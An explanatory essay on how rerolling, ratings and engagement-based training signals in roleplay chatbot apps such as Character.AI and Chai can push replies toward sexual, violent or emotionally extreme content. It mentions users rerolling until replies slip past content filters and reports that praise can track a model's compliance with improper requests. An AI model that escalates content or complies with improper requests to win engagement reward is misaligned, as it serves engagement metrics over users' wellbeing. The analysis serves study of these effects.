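# How rerolling and rating select roleplay outputs toward sexual and extreme content

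## Roleplay chatbots, rerolls and ratings

A roleplay chatbot is a program that uses a large language model to write one character's part in a conversation while the user writes the other. On apps such as Character.AI, Chai and Replika, people talk this way with invented lovers, anime heroes, mafia bosses and parents. Most of these apps let the user reject a reply, usually by rerolling, which means requesting another reply to the same message. Some apps call this a swipe, a retry or a regeneration. Some also ask the user to rate replies, for example with one to four stars or a thumbs up. By rerolling or rating, the user picks some replies over others. If those picks lean toward sexual, violent or emotionally extreme replies, and if they shape later replies, the later replies will lean that way too.

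### The apps and their characters

"Companion app" is the broader term. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, says in its product assessment *Character.AI* that social AI companions differ from assistants like ChatGPT because their main purpose is to meet users' social needs. The distinction is blurry in practice because people also use general assistants as companions. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category".

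Estimates of how many people use roleplay chatbots depend on the definition. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a national poll from May, put 27% of adult American internet users in its companion group, but that group could include anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement or personal advice in the past six months. Within the group, 17% had roleplayed scenarios they might face, which would include rehearsing a job interview. Only 9% of the group, or about one in forty of all adult internet users, had used a chatbot for romantic chat, and 8% of the group had used Character.AI.

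Character.AI had over 20 million monthly users in October 2024, and the average user spent more than an hour a day on the site, according to figures cited by Lee and Joseph (2026) in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*.

On such a site, one model can play millions of characters. Each has a character definition, the text its creator writes to tell the model whom to play. Character.AI requires a name and a greeting, which is the character's opening message. Creators can add a tagline, a short description and a field of up to 32,000 characters for backstory and manner of speech. The site calls only this last field the "definition". In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) tested whether all this text reaches the model. They made 40 copies of one character, put its age in a single field that varied between copies, and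 asked each copy how old it was. Thirty-nine answered correctly and one refused. When the researchers put contradictory ages in different fields, no field consistently determined the answer, and some copies gave an age that appeared nowhere.

Most creators write far less than the site allows. Lee and Joseph found a long description on 33% of the characters they sampled and a filled-in definition field on 4%. The greeting therefore provides much of the information that shapes the character. The manual for SillyTavern, an interface that people connect to a model of their choice, recommends a long first message because it sets the character's style and makes very short replies less likely later. If the greeting is only two lines, the model and the events of the chat determine nearly everything else about the character.

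### Why the same message gets different replies

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. For example, if a reply so far reads "She steps closer and", the model might give "smiles" a probability of 40%, "whispers" 30% and "kisses" 5% (these numbers are invented). Most draws would produce something mild, but about one in twenty would produce "kisses", and the rest of the reply would continue from there.

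*Chatting*, another page of SillyTavern's manual, describes a panel that shows users the alternative words at each point in a reply, along with their probabilities. When a user clicks a different word, the software rewrites everything after it.

In a plain reroll, the model generates a new reply from the same character definition and conversation, with no indication that the user disliked the previous reply, so the two replies differ only by chance. Candidate replies are all the replies that a model gives, or could give, to the same message. Some apps let the user type an instruction along with the reroll, which changes the probabilities of the possible replies.

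### What a reroll, a rating, an edit or an exit reveals

A log that records only the click doesn't show why a user rerolled. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the company behind Chai, assumes that a rerolled reply was neither satisfactory nor engaging. That must often be right, but the reason can vary. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Meta trains the models behind its user-made characters, lists faults that have nothing to do with intensity. The model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit, it overused stock phrases like "OMG", and it answered Hindi speakers in English. Someone might reroll over any of these. They might also reroll because the reply was too explicit or too tame, or because it was fine but they were curious what else would come up.

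A log that keeps both the rejected reply and the one the user continued from is more useful, because an analyst can compare the two. Over thousands of such pairs, any consistent difference would show. Even then, some people accept the fourth try because they are tired of clicking. Some apps also charge for a reroll as they would for a message, so a user who keeps a reply may just be saving money.

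Users rate replies deliberately, and a rating shows whether they liked the reply. But ratings are patchy, because Chai asked for them on 5% of replies, as Irvine and colleagues report, and users could ignore the request. A bigger problem is that a single number doesn't show why a user liked or disliked a reply. Users who give one star because the character made a sexual advance are recorded the same way as users who give one star because the character wouldn't.

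Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied what people write back to general chatbots and found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When they read the examples, they saw users praising the model for not refusing an improper request. Praise can therefore reflect the model's compliance more than the quality of its writing. The finding is uncertain because software sorted the messages into praise, complaint or neither, and in the harder of two tests it agreed with human labels only 55% of the time. The study also covered written remarks to assistants, so thumbs ratings in roleplay apps may not follow the same pattern.

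Edits show more about what users want than any other control, because users write the version they wanted. An edit shows, for example, whether the user removed a kiss from a reply or added one. The roleplay app Caveduck tells users that the AI will learn from their edits. It also has a separate button for reporting inappropriate messages, which at least identifies the kind of complaint. Many edits will only fix a name or a pronoun, though, and editing a reply takes more effort than rerolling it.

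Leaving the chat is the hardest signal to interpret. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), a chapter on conversational search, notes that people may leave without comment because they got what they wanted. In roleplay, the scene may have ended, the user may have had to go, or the last reply may have disgusted them. Continuing the chat is also ambiguous. One signal Nie and colleagues tried was whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. That rule counts a user who immediately tells the character to stop as continuing the conversation, but not one who loved the reply and left to cook dinner.

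Companies use such signals anyway because they are plentiful and track engagement, meaning how long, how often and for how many days people use an app. A proxy label is a mark of good or bad that a company gives a reply based on what the user did next, without asking the user. Nie and colleagues call this kind of data "inherently noisy" even after heavy filtering.

### Three kinds of intensity

Intensity is how sexual, violent or emotionally extreme a reply is. A reply can be intense in one of these ways but not the others. A gang boss can threaten a rival in a scene without sex, and a sexually explicit scene can be tender. A character who proposes marriage after a single compliment, as one Reddit user complained, is emotionally extreme but not sexual or violent.

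Kieserman and colleagues labelled these traits separately when they read the definitions of 1,468 of the most popular Character.AI characters and 1,000 chosen at random. They found that 63% of the popular characters set up an intimate relationship with the user, compared with 51% of the random ones. Violence or abuse appeared in 22% of the popular characters and 12% of the random ones, and obsessive or controlling attachment in 18% and 9%. The "intimate" label is broad enough to include a secret crush, and the violence was mostly not graphic. The researchers also counted shouting and humiliation as violence, which others might label emotional instead. These figures describe what creators wrote, not how the characters behaved once a chat began. They do show that some intensity is present before the first reroll, since users choose a character before they choose among its replies.

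Whether sexual intensity is a problem depends on who is reading and whether they asked for it. Adults who ask for explicit fiction are doing what people have long done in fan fiction and text roleplay, and how far a company should restrict them is contested. Participants from industry, academia and civil society disagreed about this at the 2025 Stanford workshop behind Linthicum's report. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examines reviews in which users of the companion app Replika complained of sexual replies they had not asked for or had refused. If the user is a minor, asking for sexual content doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. Hwb, the Welsh Government's education site, warns families that Character.AI characters sometimes use suggestive language without prompting, and the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. The same paragraph could appear in any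 of these situations, so a rise in average sexual intensity does not by itself measure harm.

### Selecting a reply and selecting a model

Within a single chat, selection works without training. The user rerolls until they get a reply they like, then writes back, and the kept reply becomes part of the text the model uses to generate the next one. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change, so the effect disappears when the user starts a new chat with the same character, unless the app carries notes over.

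Selection of the model happens when a company trains on many users' choices. It reaches everyone, including people who never touched the reroll button. The machinery has a few standard parts:

- A reward model is a model that predicts how well a reply will go down. The company trains it on labels or comparisons, which may come from ratings, proxy labels or paid annotators, and it then scores replies that no user has seen.
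- Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that its weights change. If the examples are replies that users liked, similar replies become likelier in every later chat.
- Best-of-N selection means drawing N candidate replies and showing the user the one that the reward model scores highest. In effect the app rerolls before the user sees anything.

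Best-of-N selection, which Chai used, is an awkward case because it changes the replies every user sees without changing the chatbot's own weights. The company trained a reward model on users' behaviour, and switching that model off would bring back the old mix of replies.

The *character book*, an undated Character.AI guide for creators, lists the current conversation and training from conversations, for example through star ratings, among the things that shape a reply. It says that user feedback "will slowly influence Character responses", but doesn't explain how the training worked or in which direction it changed replies.

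A user in a long chat can't tell which route produced a strange reply. Some Reddit users quoted by Kieserman and colleagues blamed such replies on what other people had taught the bots. They may have been right, but a few kept replies earlier in the same conversation could have the same effect. A cleaner test would be to send the same message to the same character in many fresh chats, before and after the company updates its model. If the share of sexual replies changes, that user's history isn't the cause, but the cause could still be new training text or a new filter rather than feedback.

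For either route, the selection gradient describes which way the choices push a trait, and how hard. The term is borrowed loosely from evolutionary biology, where it means a regression slope. For chatbot replies, it means the covariance between the trait and the reward, or how far the two rise and fall together. For a single trait, the slope and the covariance have the same sign. The gradient for sexual intensity is positive if more sexual candidates tend to earn more reward, negative if they tend to earn less, and close to zero if the two are unrelated. Each kind of intensity has its own gradient. For example, users could reward possessive declarations of love and be indifferent to violence.

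Replies on a roleplay app could grow more intense for three reasons. A minority of users may want such replies and reroll, rate and chat so much that their choices outweigh everyone else's. Content filters (classifiers that block messages or replies, or remove them from training data) and users' attempts to get past them may together change which choices the company records. Or the feedback signal itself may be biased toward extreme replies, so that training on it would raise intensity even if few users wanted that and no filter were in place. These causes can combine. For instance, a filter that blocks most explicit replies gives the users who want them a reason to reroll far more often than anyone else.

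## How rerolling changes a single conversation

Suppose a character gives an explicit reply 10% of the time, and a user who wants one rerolls until it appears. (The 10% and the starting figures in the other worked examples are illustrative.) In a plain reroll the model starts from the same text each time, so the draws are independent, and each has a 90% chance of not being explicit. The chance that none of five draws is explicit is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one is explicit is 41%. With ten draws, that chance rises to 65%. In general, if a kind of reply has probability p, the chance of at least one in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

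This user needs ten draws on average, but the number varies a lot. Just over half of such searches end within seven draws, and about one in ten takes more than 22.

The formula slightly overstates the effect of rerolling, because the 10% would probably be an average over very different scenes. If half of the user's messages have a 20% chance of an explicit reply and the other half have no chance, the average is still 10%, but five draws produce an explicit reply only 34% of the time, since rerolling has no effect on the second half. Rerolling can only produce replies that the model might have written anyway. It also works poorly for very rare content, because at 1% the average search takes 100 draws. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, includes a post by a user who wanted one very specific and uncommon sexual interaction and got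 it from a chatbot. The post doesn't mention rerolling, and typing such a specific request would work better than rerolling for it.

Intensity comes in degrees, so sorting replies into explicit and not explicit is crude. If the intensity of candidate replies follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) and the user keeps the most intense of n replies, the kept reply will on average be about 0.56 standard deviations above the model's usual level for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. The best of four is then more intense than roughly 85% of what the model writes in that spot. Later draws add less. The second adds 0.56 standard deviations, while the fifth to eighth add about 0.1 each, because a new reply is kept only if it is more intense than all the earlier ones, and the chance of that on the nth draw is 1/n.

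Some users do draw that many. A writer at RoboRhythms, a commercial blog, recalls using eight or nine swipes on a single message to get a reply that stayed in character, though one person's memory is little evidence of typical use. In March 2026, Character.AI announced that it would limit swipes for free users but not for subscribers (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Users mentioned a limit of ten a day, which nobody had confirmed. If that figure is right, a free user looking for a kind of reply that appears 10% of the time would use nearly a day's swipes on one message, so the limit should weaken selection by free users but not by subscribers.

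### The kept reply and the next one

The reply a user keeps affects the replies that come after it, but these sums treat each message as independent. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) write the reply in round t as r_t = f(persona, h_{t−1}, u_t), where h_{t−1} is the history of earlier messages and their replies, and u_t is the user's new message. The history doesn't include replies the user swiped away.

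The same design goes back to AI Dungeon, an early text adventure that ran on the language model GPT-2. Its StoryManager component combined the model's text and the player's actions into a story and kept it in memory. Players could return to an earlier step with the "revert" command or rewrite the model's text with "alter". *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) contrasts altering a reply with asking for a fresh one, "as if no lessons had been learned". Nothing carries over from the rejected reply, but the player's choice still affects what follows through the reply that stays in the story.

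Suppose that keeping one explicit reply raises the chance that the next is explicit from 10% to 30%. The chance of getting at least one explicit reply in five draws then rises from 41% to 83%, and the average number of draws needed to get one falls from ten to just over three.

This gives a simple model of the loop over a long chat, if we assume that only the latest kept reply affects the next one. A user who never rerolls gets explicit replies 12.5% of the time, slightly more than the original 10%. A user who takes up to five draws per message, and stops at the first explicit one, gets them 71% of the time. If the kept reply had no effect on the next one, that same user would get them 41% of the time. In this example, the chat history raises the share of explicit replies only slightly by itself, but much more when the user keeps choosing them.

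Whether such a chat levels off or keeps getting more intense depends on how much of each choice carries over to the next round. In the bell curve example, a user always keeps the most intense of four replies. If half of the kept reply's distance above the original average carries over to the next round's average, the kept replies are about 1.03, 1.54 and 1.80 standard deviations above the original average in the first three rounds, and never exceed 2.06. If all of it carries over, each round adds another 1.03 without limit. Nie and colleagues found that Meta's models amplify the style of earlier turns, which suggests that some of it does carry over, but there doesn't seem to be a published figure for how much one kept reply shifts the next in roleplay.

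The user's own message also goes into the history. Someone who keeps a reply with a kiss in it will usually continue the kiss in their next message, and that message might influence the bot's next reply more than the kept reply does. Users have theories about both. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, analysed 22,374 discussions from Character.AI's subreddit. One user there said that people who write single-sentence messages shouldn't be surprised when the bot does the same. Another believed that editing a reply slightly toward what they wanted brought the next reply closer to it. Both beliefs fit how language models work, but neither user tested them.

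Some interfaces let users steer the output more precisely than rerolling does. A word with a probability of 5% would take 20 draws on average to appear, but users can select it with one click in SillyTavern's panel of alternative words. They can also undo the loop by hiding a message from the model or branching off from an earlier point in the story.

### Rerolling in the other direction

Rerolling works equally well for keeping a conversation mild. A user who rejects explicit replies from the same character will accept nine out of ten replies, so one draw is usually enough, and the chance of getting two explicit replies in a row is 1%. If this user keeps the mildest of four replies, it will be 1.03 standard deviations below average. The conversation history stays mild, so later replies have nothing explicit to build on.

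The user who wants explicit replies rerolls far more often, though. They average nine rerolls per message before any explicit text enters the history, while the user who doesn't want explicit replies averages about one every nine messages. That is 81 times as many rerolls, even if both users care equally about getting their way. The gap comes entirely from how rare explicit replies are in this example. If half of all replies were explicit, the two users would reroll equally often.

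Explicit replies are harder to avoid once the history contains explicit text. This can happen when the user argues with the character instead of rerolling, which leaves both the explicit reply and the argument in the history. One user in Ma and colleagues' data worked around this by telling the bot to stop and then deleting that instruction so that the story still read well.

Some users reroll for reasons unrelated to intensity, such as repetition. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 replies are explicit, and a fifth of both explicit and mild replies are repetitive. Discarding the repetitive ones leaves 80 explicit replies out of 800, which is still 10%. But if explicit replies rely more on stock phrases, so that 40% of them are repetitive while the rate for mild replies stays at a fifth, the remaining 780 replies include 60 explicit ones, or just under 8%. The user would then be selecting against explicit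 replies without meaning to.

If intensity and the quality the user cares about are jointly normal, the expected shift in intensity is the correlation between them multiplied by the expected maximum quality among the draws, with both traits measured in standard deviations from their means. With four draws and a correlation of 0.3, intensity rises by about 0.31 standard deviations on average. It doesn't change if the correlation is zero, and it falls if the correlation is negative.

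Rerolling to keep a character in character sounds neutral but often changes how violent or emotionally intense the kept replies are. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied what 4,172 members of Character.AI's official Discord server wrote, half of them aged 13 to 17. One complained that villains "suddenly have morals" and refuse to murder anyone. If that user rerolls until the villain acts like a villain, the kept replies will be more violent. A 13-year-old in the same study complained that characters kept getting jealous even though their descriptions didn't mention jealousy. If this user rerolled to keep those characters true to their descriptions, the kept replies would be less emotionally intense.

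### What users say about their reasons

Most of the evidence on why people reroll comes from forum posts, and a lot of it concerns malfunctions. One user in Ma and colleagues' study was playing a suspect under interrogation and produced a DNA test that proved their innocence, but the character remained suspicious. Someone else advised fixing errors like this by swiping for new answers, deleting messages, or editing the offending word out "until it gets the hint". Others complained about characters who didn't recognise their own first names, or who spent several replies "watching" and "observing" when they were supposed to be eating a steak. Blake and colleagues' data included characters in wheelchairs who got up and walked.

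Tests of models find similar faults. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) is a benchmark in which a model narrates an interactive story. In a scenario from *From Russia with Love*, the player sent a message, and the narrator replied that the player had deleted it unsent. In one from *Casino Royale*, the player pointed out two suspects, and the narrator said that neither existed. Any user might want to reroll replies like these, whatever they think about sex or violence. The benchmark doesn't include rerolls, so it shows why people might reroll but not how often they do.

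Other users want less romance. Young people in Blake and colleagues' study described unwanted advances from characters they had cast as parents or siblings, and some asked for characters who would seek consent first or just be friends. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, describes a user whose female character was interested only in women, but a male character pursued her anyway. Users had to keep correcting the chatbot to keep the identities and limits they had set. Rerolling is one way to correct it, though the users quoted in that study don't say which method they used.

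Many other users want more sexual or violent content. Kieserman and colleagues found that complaints about too little sexual content were far more common on Reddit than complaints about too much. Those posts were about a platform that filtered sexual replies, so they can't show what the balance would be without a filter. A user who keeps redrawing until a reply gets past the filter is running the same search as in the first example, with a lower p. Blake and colleagues also quote requests for more violence and gore. Some people want more extreme content at some times and less at others. Ma and colleagues classified roughly a tenth of all the discussions as being about managing boundaries. These included privacy worries, a user trying to keep a story suitable for children, and a user testing whether a character would mutilate someone.

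So some users would select in one direction, some in the other, and some in neither. The posts can't show how many rerolls each group makes. People write on Reddit when something annoys or amuses them, and a person who swipes three times out of curiosity has no reason to post about it. Users who complain about a reply also don't always say what they did next.

### Drift in long chats

The best measurement of long persona chats suggests that they do not grow more intense when nobody rerolls. If they did, rerolling would be a less important explanation for intense content. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave seven models eight personas, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. At ten points along the way, they tested how well each model kept to its persona and whether it refused unsafe requests. As the conversations went on, the models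 drifted back toward their default behavior and refused more unsafe requests. At the start, they had been more willing to comply with such requests than the same models without a persona.

This study is useful because it shows drift without selection. The researchers fixed the user's messages in advance and set the models to choose the most likely word every time, so a reroll would have produced the same reply. But the messages were interview questions and everyday tasks like planning a trip, and the tests didn't measure sexual content. A romance that the user and the model both keep going might drift differently.

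Subject matter seems to affect drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three models' internal activity along a line that runs from the default assistant toward other roles. Conversations about therapy and philosophy moved away from the assistant most often, coding conversations stayed in place, and writing conversations sometimes moved back toward it. Distance from the assistant doesn't measure intensity, since a gentle librarian might be as far from it as a mafia boss.

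Evidence also suggests that models pick up style from the text they respond to. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial topics with each other for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation settled into a pattern typical of that model. When two different models debated, they influenced each other's style, and some models had much more influence than others. The paper also mentions Anthropic's 2025 report that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk, moved through philosophy to effusive mutual gratitude in more than 90% of conversations. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied with a slightly more intense version of what it had received. These conversations escalated emotionally without a user choosing between responses, so rerolling can't be the only cause of emotional escalation.

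*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that in real users' chats, after a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average as after other messages. A romantic reply that a user keeps may therefore influence more later replies. This is a correlation, though, and people who were going to chat for hours anyway may be more likely to flirt.

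None of these studies combines a long roleplay with a user who picks among candidate replies. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark with a simulated user, probably comes closest. The user is told to keep escalating when the chatbot objects, perhaps by a less direct route, but it does this only by writing new messages, never by rerolling replies. Letting it draw up to five replies per message and comparing the result with a single draw would measure how much rerolling adds.

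A smaller experiment could replace the invented jump from 10% to 30% with a measured one. A researcher would make two copies of a roleplay chat, keep an explicit reply in one and a mild reply in the other, send the same next message to both, and generate a few hundred replies from each. Anyone with an open-weight model could do this. To learn why people reroll, researchers would need an app's logs, including rejected replies, and preferably users' answers to a short question asked of a sample of them right after they swipe.

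## How rerolls and ratings become a training signal

Once a company trains on its logs, one user's rerolls can change the replies that other users get. Chai is the best-documented case among companion apps, although Meta has also described how it trains its character models on feedback. When Irvine and colleagues wrote their paper in March 2023, Chai's chatbot was GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on novels and other literature because standard dialogue data had produced bland replies. Irvine and colleagues did not change this model's weights, but used a smaller reward model to choose which of four candidate replies to show.

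### Turning clicks into labels

To train the reward model, Chai needed labelled replies. Hiring annotators would have been slow and expensive, and Irvine and colleagues thought annotators would struggle to judge how engaging a reply was. They used their users' behaviour instead, and tried three rules:

- Continuation: a reply is good if the user sent at least K more messages after it, so the last K replies of every chat are bad.
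- No reroll: a reply is good unless the user rerolled it.
- Stars: a reply is good if the user's rating reached a threshold, which the researchers set at two, three or four stars out of four.

The continuation and reroll labels are proxy labels. Suppose a chat has six replies, the user rerolled the third one once, and K is 2. Continuation labels mark the fifth and sixth replies as bad. Reroll labels mark the rejected version of the third reply as bad and everything else as good, including the reply that made the user leave.

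Some labels will be wrong for reasons unrelated to the reply. Chai limited free users to 70 messages a day, and its data for 25 October 2022 show a spike in chats that stopped at that length. If those users never resumed the same chat, continuation labels marked the last replies before the limit as bad, even if the users were enjoying the scene.

Proxy labels were far more plentiful than ratings. In a blog post about the same work, Chai reported over 70 million replies a day. Users rerolled about 20% of them, edited 3% and rated 1%, and about 6 million conversations ended each day. The app requested ratings on 5% of replies, so users seem to have ignored about four in five requests, if the two figures come from the same period. Chai also treated an edit as a sign of a bad reply, because it assumed people edit a reply only after several rerolls have failed.

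The way a log stores rejected replies can bias the labels, even if users' tastes are evenly split. In the earlier example, a character gives explicit replies 10% of the time, one user rerolls until an explicit reply appears, and another rerolls every explicit reply. If both send the same number of messages and the log keeps every version, 90% of the mild replies are labeled bad, compared with 10% of the explicit ones, because the user who wants explicit replies rerolls much more often. The bias disappears if the log keeps only the first version of each reply, since half of the mild replies and half of the explicit ones are then labeled bad.

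Irvine and colleagues describe one row of data per turn, which suggests that they avoided the worst of this problem, but they don't say which version of a rerolled reply they kept. The reward model also takes part of the preceding conversation as input, so it could partly distinguish the two users.

### Choosing one reply out of four

The reward model estimates the probability that a reply r would earn a good label, given the conversation so far:

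R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, conversation so far)

Here y is 1 for a good reply and 0 for a bad one. Irvine and colleagues built R from GPT-2, an older language model, by adding a layer that outputs a score instead of the next word. In its final form it read the last 256 tokens of the chat, or roughly the last 200 words. The app then showed the candidate with the highest score:

shown reply = argmax R(r), for r in {r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄}

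"Argmax" means the option that gives the largest value. If the four scores are 0.62, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.70, the user sees only the second reply. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so a reward model that gives explicit replies a tiny advantage will select them whenever the candidates are otherwise close, which may often be the case in chitchat.

Each label applies to a single reply and doesn't record which of two replies to the same message a user preferred, so the labels can reflect differences between users as well as between replies. If people who chat for hours also tend to write explicit scenes, continuation labels would mark explicit replies as good more often, even if those replies had no effect on whether anyone stayed. Much of this bias cancels out when the system chooses among the four candidates, because they all answer the same message in the same scene. But the reward model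 may still score a more explicit candidate higher because of who usually receives such replies.

### What the live tests found

To test a reward model, Chai randomly assigned some users to the plain chatbot and others to the same chatbot with best-of-4 selection. It tracked them for twelve hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions, and compared the groups' average conversation length.

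The first reward models, trained on at most 165,000 rows of data, lengthened conversations by 1% to 9%. Each tenfold increase in rows added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5. With 12 million rows, training on continuation labels lengthened conversations by 50.9%, and training on reroll labels lengthened them by 20.6%. Irvine and colleagues weren't surprised by the gap, because predicting whether a chat will continue is nearly the same as predicting its length, which the test measures.

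A longer test gave a different ranking. Chai assigned new users to four groups and followed them for 30 days. One group had no reward model, and the other three had reward models that each predicted a different event. The table shows the changes relative to the group without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Reroll rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
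| The chat continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not reroll | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30% increase raises that to 13. The margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 percentage points, so the combined label's lead over reroll labels alone could be due to chance. Both also beat continuation labels, by margins that are harder to attribute to chance.

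Reroll labels barely lengthened chats, but they raised retention about twice as much as continuation labels did. This may be because a reply that ends in a question or a cliffhanger often gets an answer, which is enough for a good continuation label. Reroll labels may better identify nonsense and broken storylines, which people might tolerate for an evening but not for a month. Irvine and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Oddly, a reward model that predicted rerolls didn't reduce them any more than one that predicted continuation. Perhaps some people reroll out of habit, whatever the reply is like.

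Figures from different tests aren't comparable. Continuation labels lengthened chats by 50.9% in one test and 23.6% in another, but the tests used reward models of different sizes, and the 30-day test followed only new users. The paper is also a rough draft in places. It prints one table twice, has an "X%" where a result should be, and still contains a note to add an explanation.

The measure of conversation length has a larger weakness, which Irvine and colleagues explain in their appendix. On 25 October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Because a few very long chats can greatly change the average, the researchers averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. The length results therefore leave out the longest chats, and a reply that extended a chat from 90 messages to 110 would remove it from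 the average.

The training data may instead have been weighted toward long conversations. Each conversation supplied one row per chatbot turn, so a 5,000-message chat would supply about 2,500 rows and a typical one about five, unless Chai capped the number. By the appendix's figures, the 1.2% of conversations with over 500 messages contained roughly twice as many messages as the shorter half of conversations combined, and possibly more. A reward model trained on an uncapped sample would have learned disproportionately from these long conversations.

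Irvine and colleagues also tested their reward model on Pygmalion, a chatbot that other developers had fine-tuned from GPT-J. Switching to Pygmalion lengthened conversations by about 17%, adding the reward model lengthened them by about 37%, and the two gains were roughly additive. The reward model had evidently learned something about users' reactions that wasn't specific to one chatbot. If it had also learned to favor intense replies, that preference would probably have carried over to Pygmalion.

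The other test varied the number of candidates. Increasing it from four to eight lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, and increasing it from four to sixteen lengthened them by 13.6%. But each doubling also doubled the computation needed to generate replies, and slower replies shortened conversations, by 3% with an artificial delay of one second and by 6% with two. Irvine and colleagues continued to use four candidates.

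### Why four-star ratings barely helped

Most of the ratings Chai collected were high, with 84.3% at four stars, 10.8% at three, 3.1% at two and 1.6% at one. Irvine and colleagues trained separate reward models to predict whether a reply would get at least two, three or four stars. The two-star model lengthened conversations by 8.7% and the three-star model by 9.8%, a difference within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. The four-star model lengthened them by only 1.2%, which could easily be chance.

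The distribution of ratings helps explain this. If only four stars count as good, about 70% of the bad examples are three-star replies, which the user presumably thought were fine. The reward model then mostly learns to separate fine replies from great ones, and that difference seems to have little effect on how long people chat. If three stars also count as good, every bad example got one or two stars. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding the best ones.

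This gives the least popular 5% or so of rated replies an unusually large influence on how intense the app becomes. Training the model to avoid such replies would make the app milder if most were unwanted sexual advances, more explicit if most were refusals, and neither if most were gibberish. The published ratings are only totals, so we can't tell from them which case applies.

### The missing measurement

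All the results so far concern how long people chatted, how often they rerolled and whether they came back. Irvine and colleagues didn't report how sexual, violent or emotionally extreme the selected replies were, and their appendix covers only conversation lengths. A 30% gain in retention could equally come from a reward model that favoured explicit replies or from one that mostly rejected nonsensical ones.

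Researchers could fill this gap without live users. Irvine and colleagues released their conversations and labels, and Chai (2023) later posted a reward-model dataset of 49,600 rows on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A researcher could retrain the reward model, have GPT-J write four candidate replies to each of 10,000 messages, and run separate classifiers for sexual, violent and emotionally extreme content on all 40,000 replies. To measure the effect of selection, the researcher would take the share of explicit replies among the 10,000 that the reward model scored highest for each message and subtract the share among all the candidates. If about 10% of replies were explicit, the random error on the share among the selected replies would be about 0.3 percentage points.

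Comparing winning and losing replies from the same scene would also avoid confusing the effect of a reply with the kind of user who receives it. Counting how often explicit replies in the log have good labels would mix the two up.

The experiment's results would apply only to the 2023 system. The experiment could also miss effects that build up over a conversation, because the 10,000 messages would come from chats that had already happened. To catch those effects, the researcher would need a simulated user who keeps responding to the selected replies.

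### Chai after 2023

Best-of-N selection is expensive because the app pays for N replies and shows one. In a blog post, Chai promised a sequel on using reinforcement learning to get the same quality from a single reply. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The preference then remains in the chatbot's weights even if the reward model is switched off. Irvine and colleagues also planned a "data fly-wheel", which would use the latest conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn. Each new round of labels would then come from users reacting to replies that the previous round had shaped.

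Chai's later pages suggest that it carried out much of this plan. Chai's *Applied Research*, an undated page, includes rejection sampling (another name for best-of-N) and DPO among the company's methods. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, needs no separate reward model. It learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a chosen reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ to the same message. If π is the probability that the chatbot gives to a reply and π₀ is the probability before training, DPO increases

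log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)]

which means that the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. A reroll supplies such a pair almost for free, since the user rejected one reply and kept another. A user who rerolls nine times before keeping a reply could supply nine pairs with the same winner.

Chai's June 2025 press release also names SimPO and CPO, close relatives of DPO, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO draws several replies to one message, scores them, and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Chai credits the results to "real human preference signals", which could mean rerolls, ratings or direct comparisons. Its more recent announcement, *AI Post Training*, describes ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning, now on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is more than 250 times the size of GPT-J.

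Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, gave more detail in an early 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*. By then Chai was generating 16 candidates for each reply. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 is about 1.7 times as far above average as the best of four, and any trait that rises with the score also shifts about 1.7 times as far. Beauchamp described a simple reward model that predicts whether the user will respond, which is the 2023 continuation label with K set to 1.

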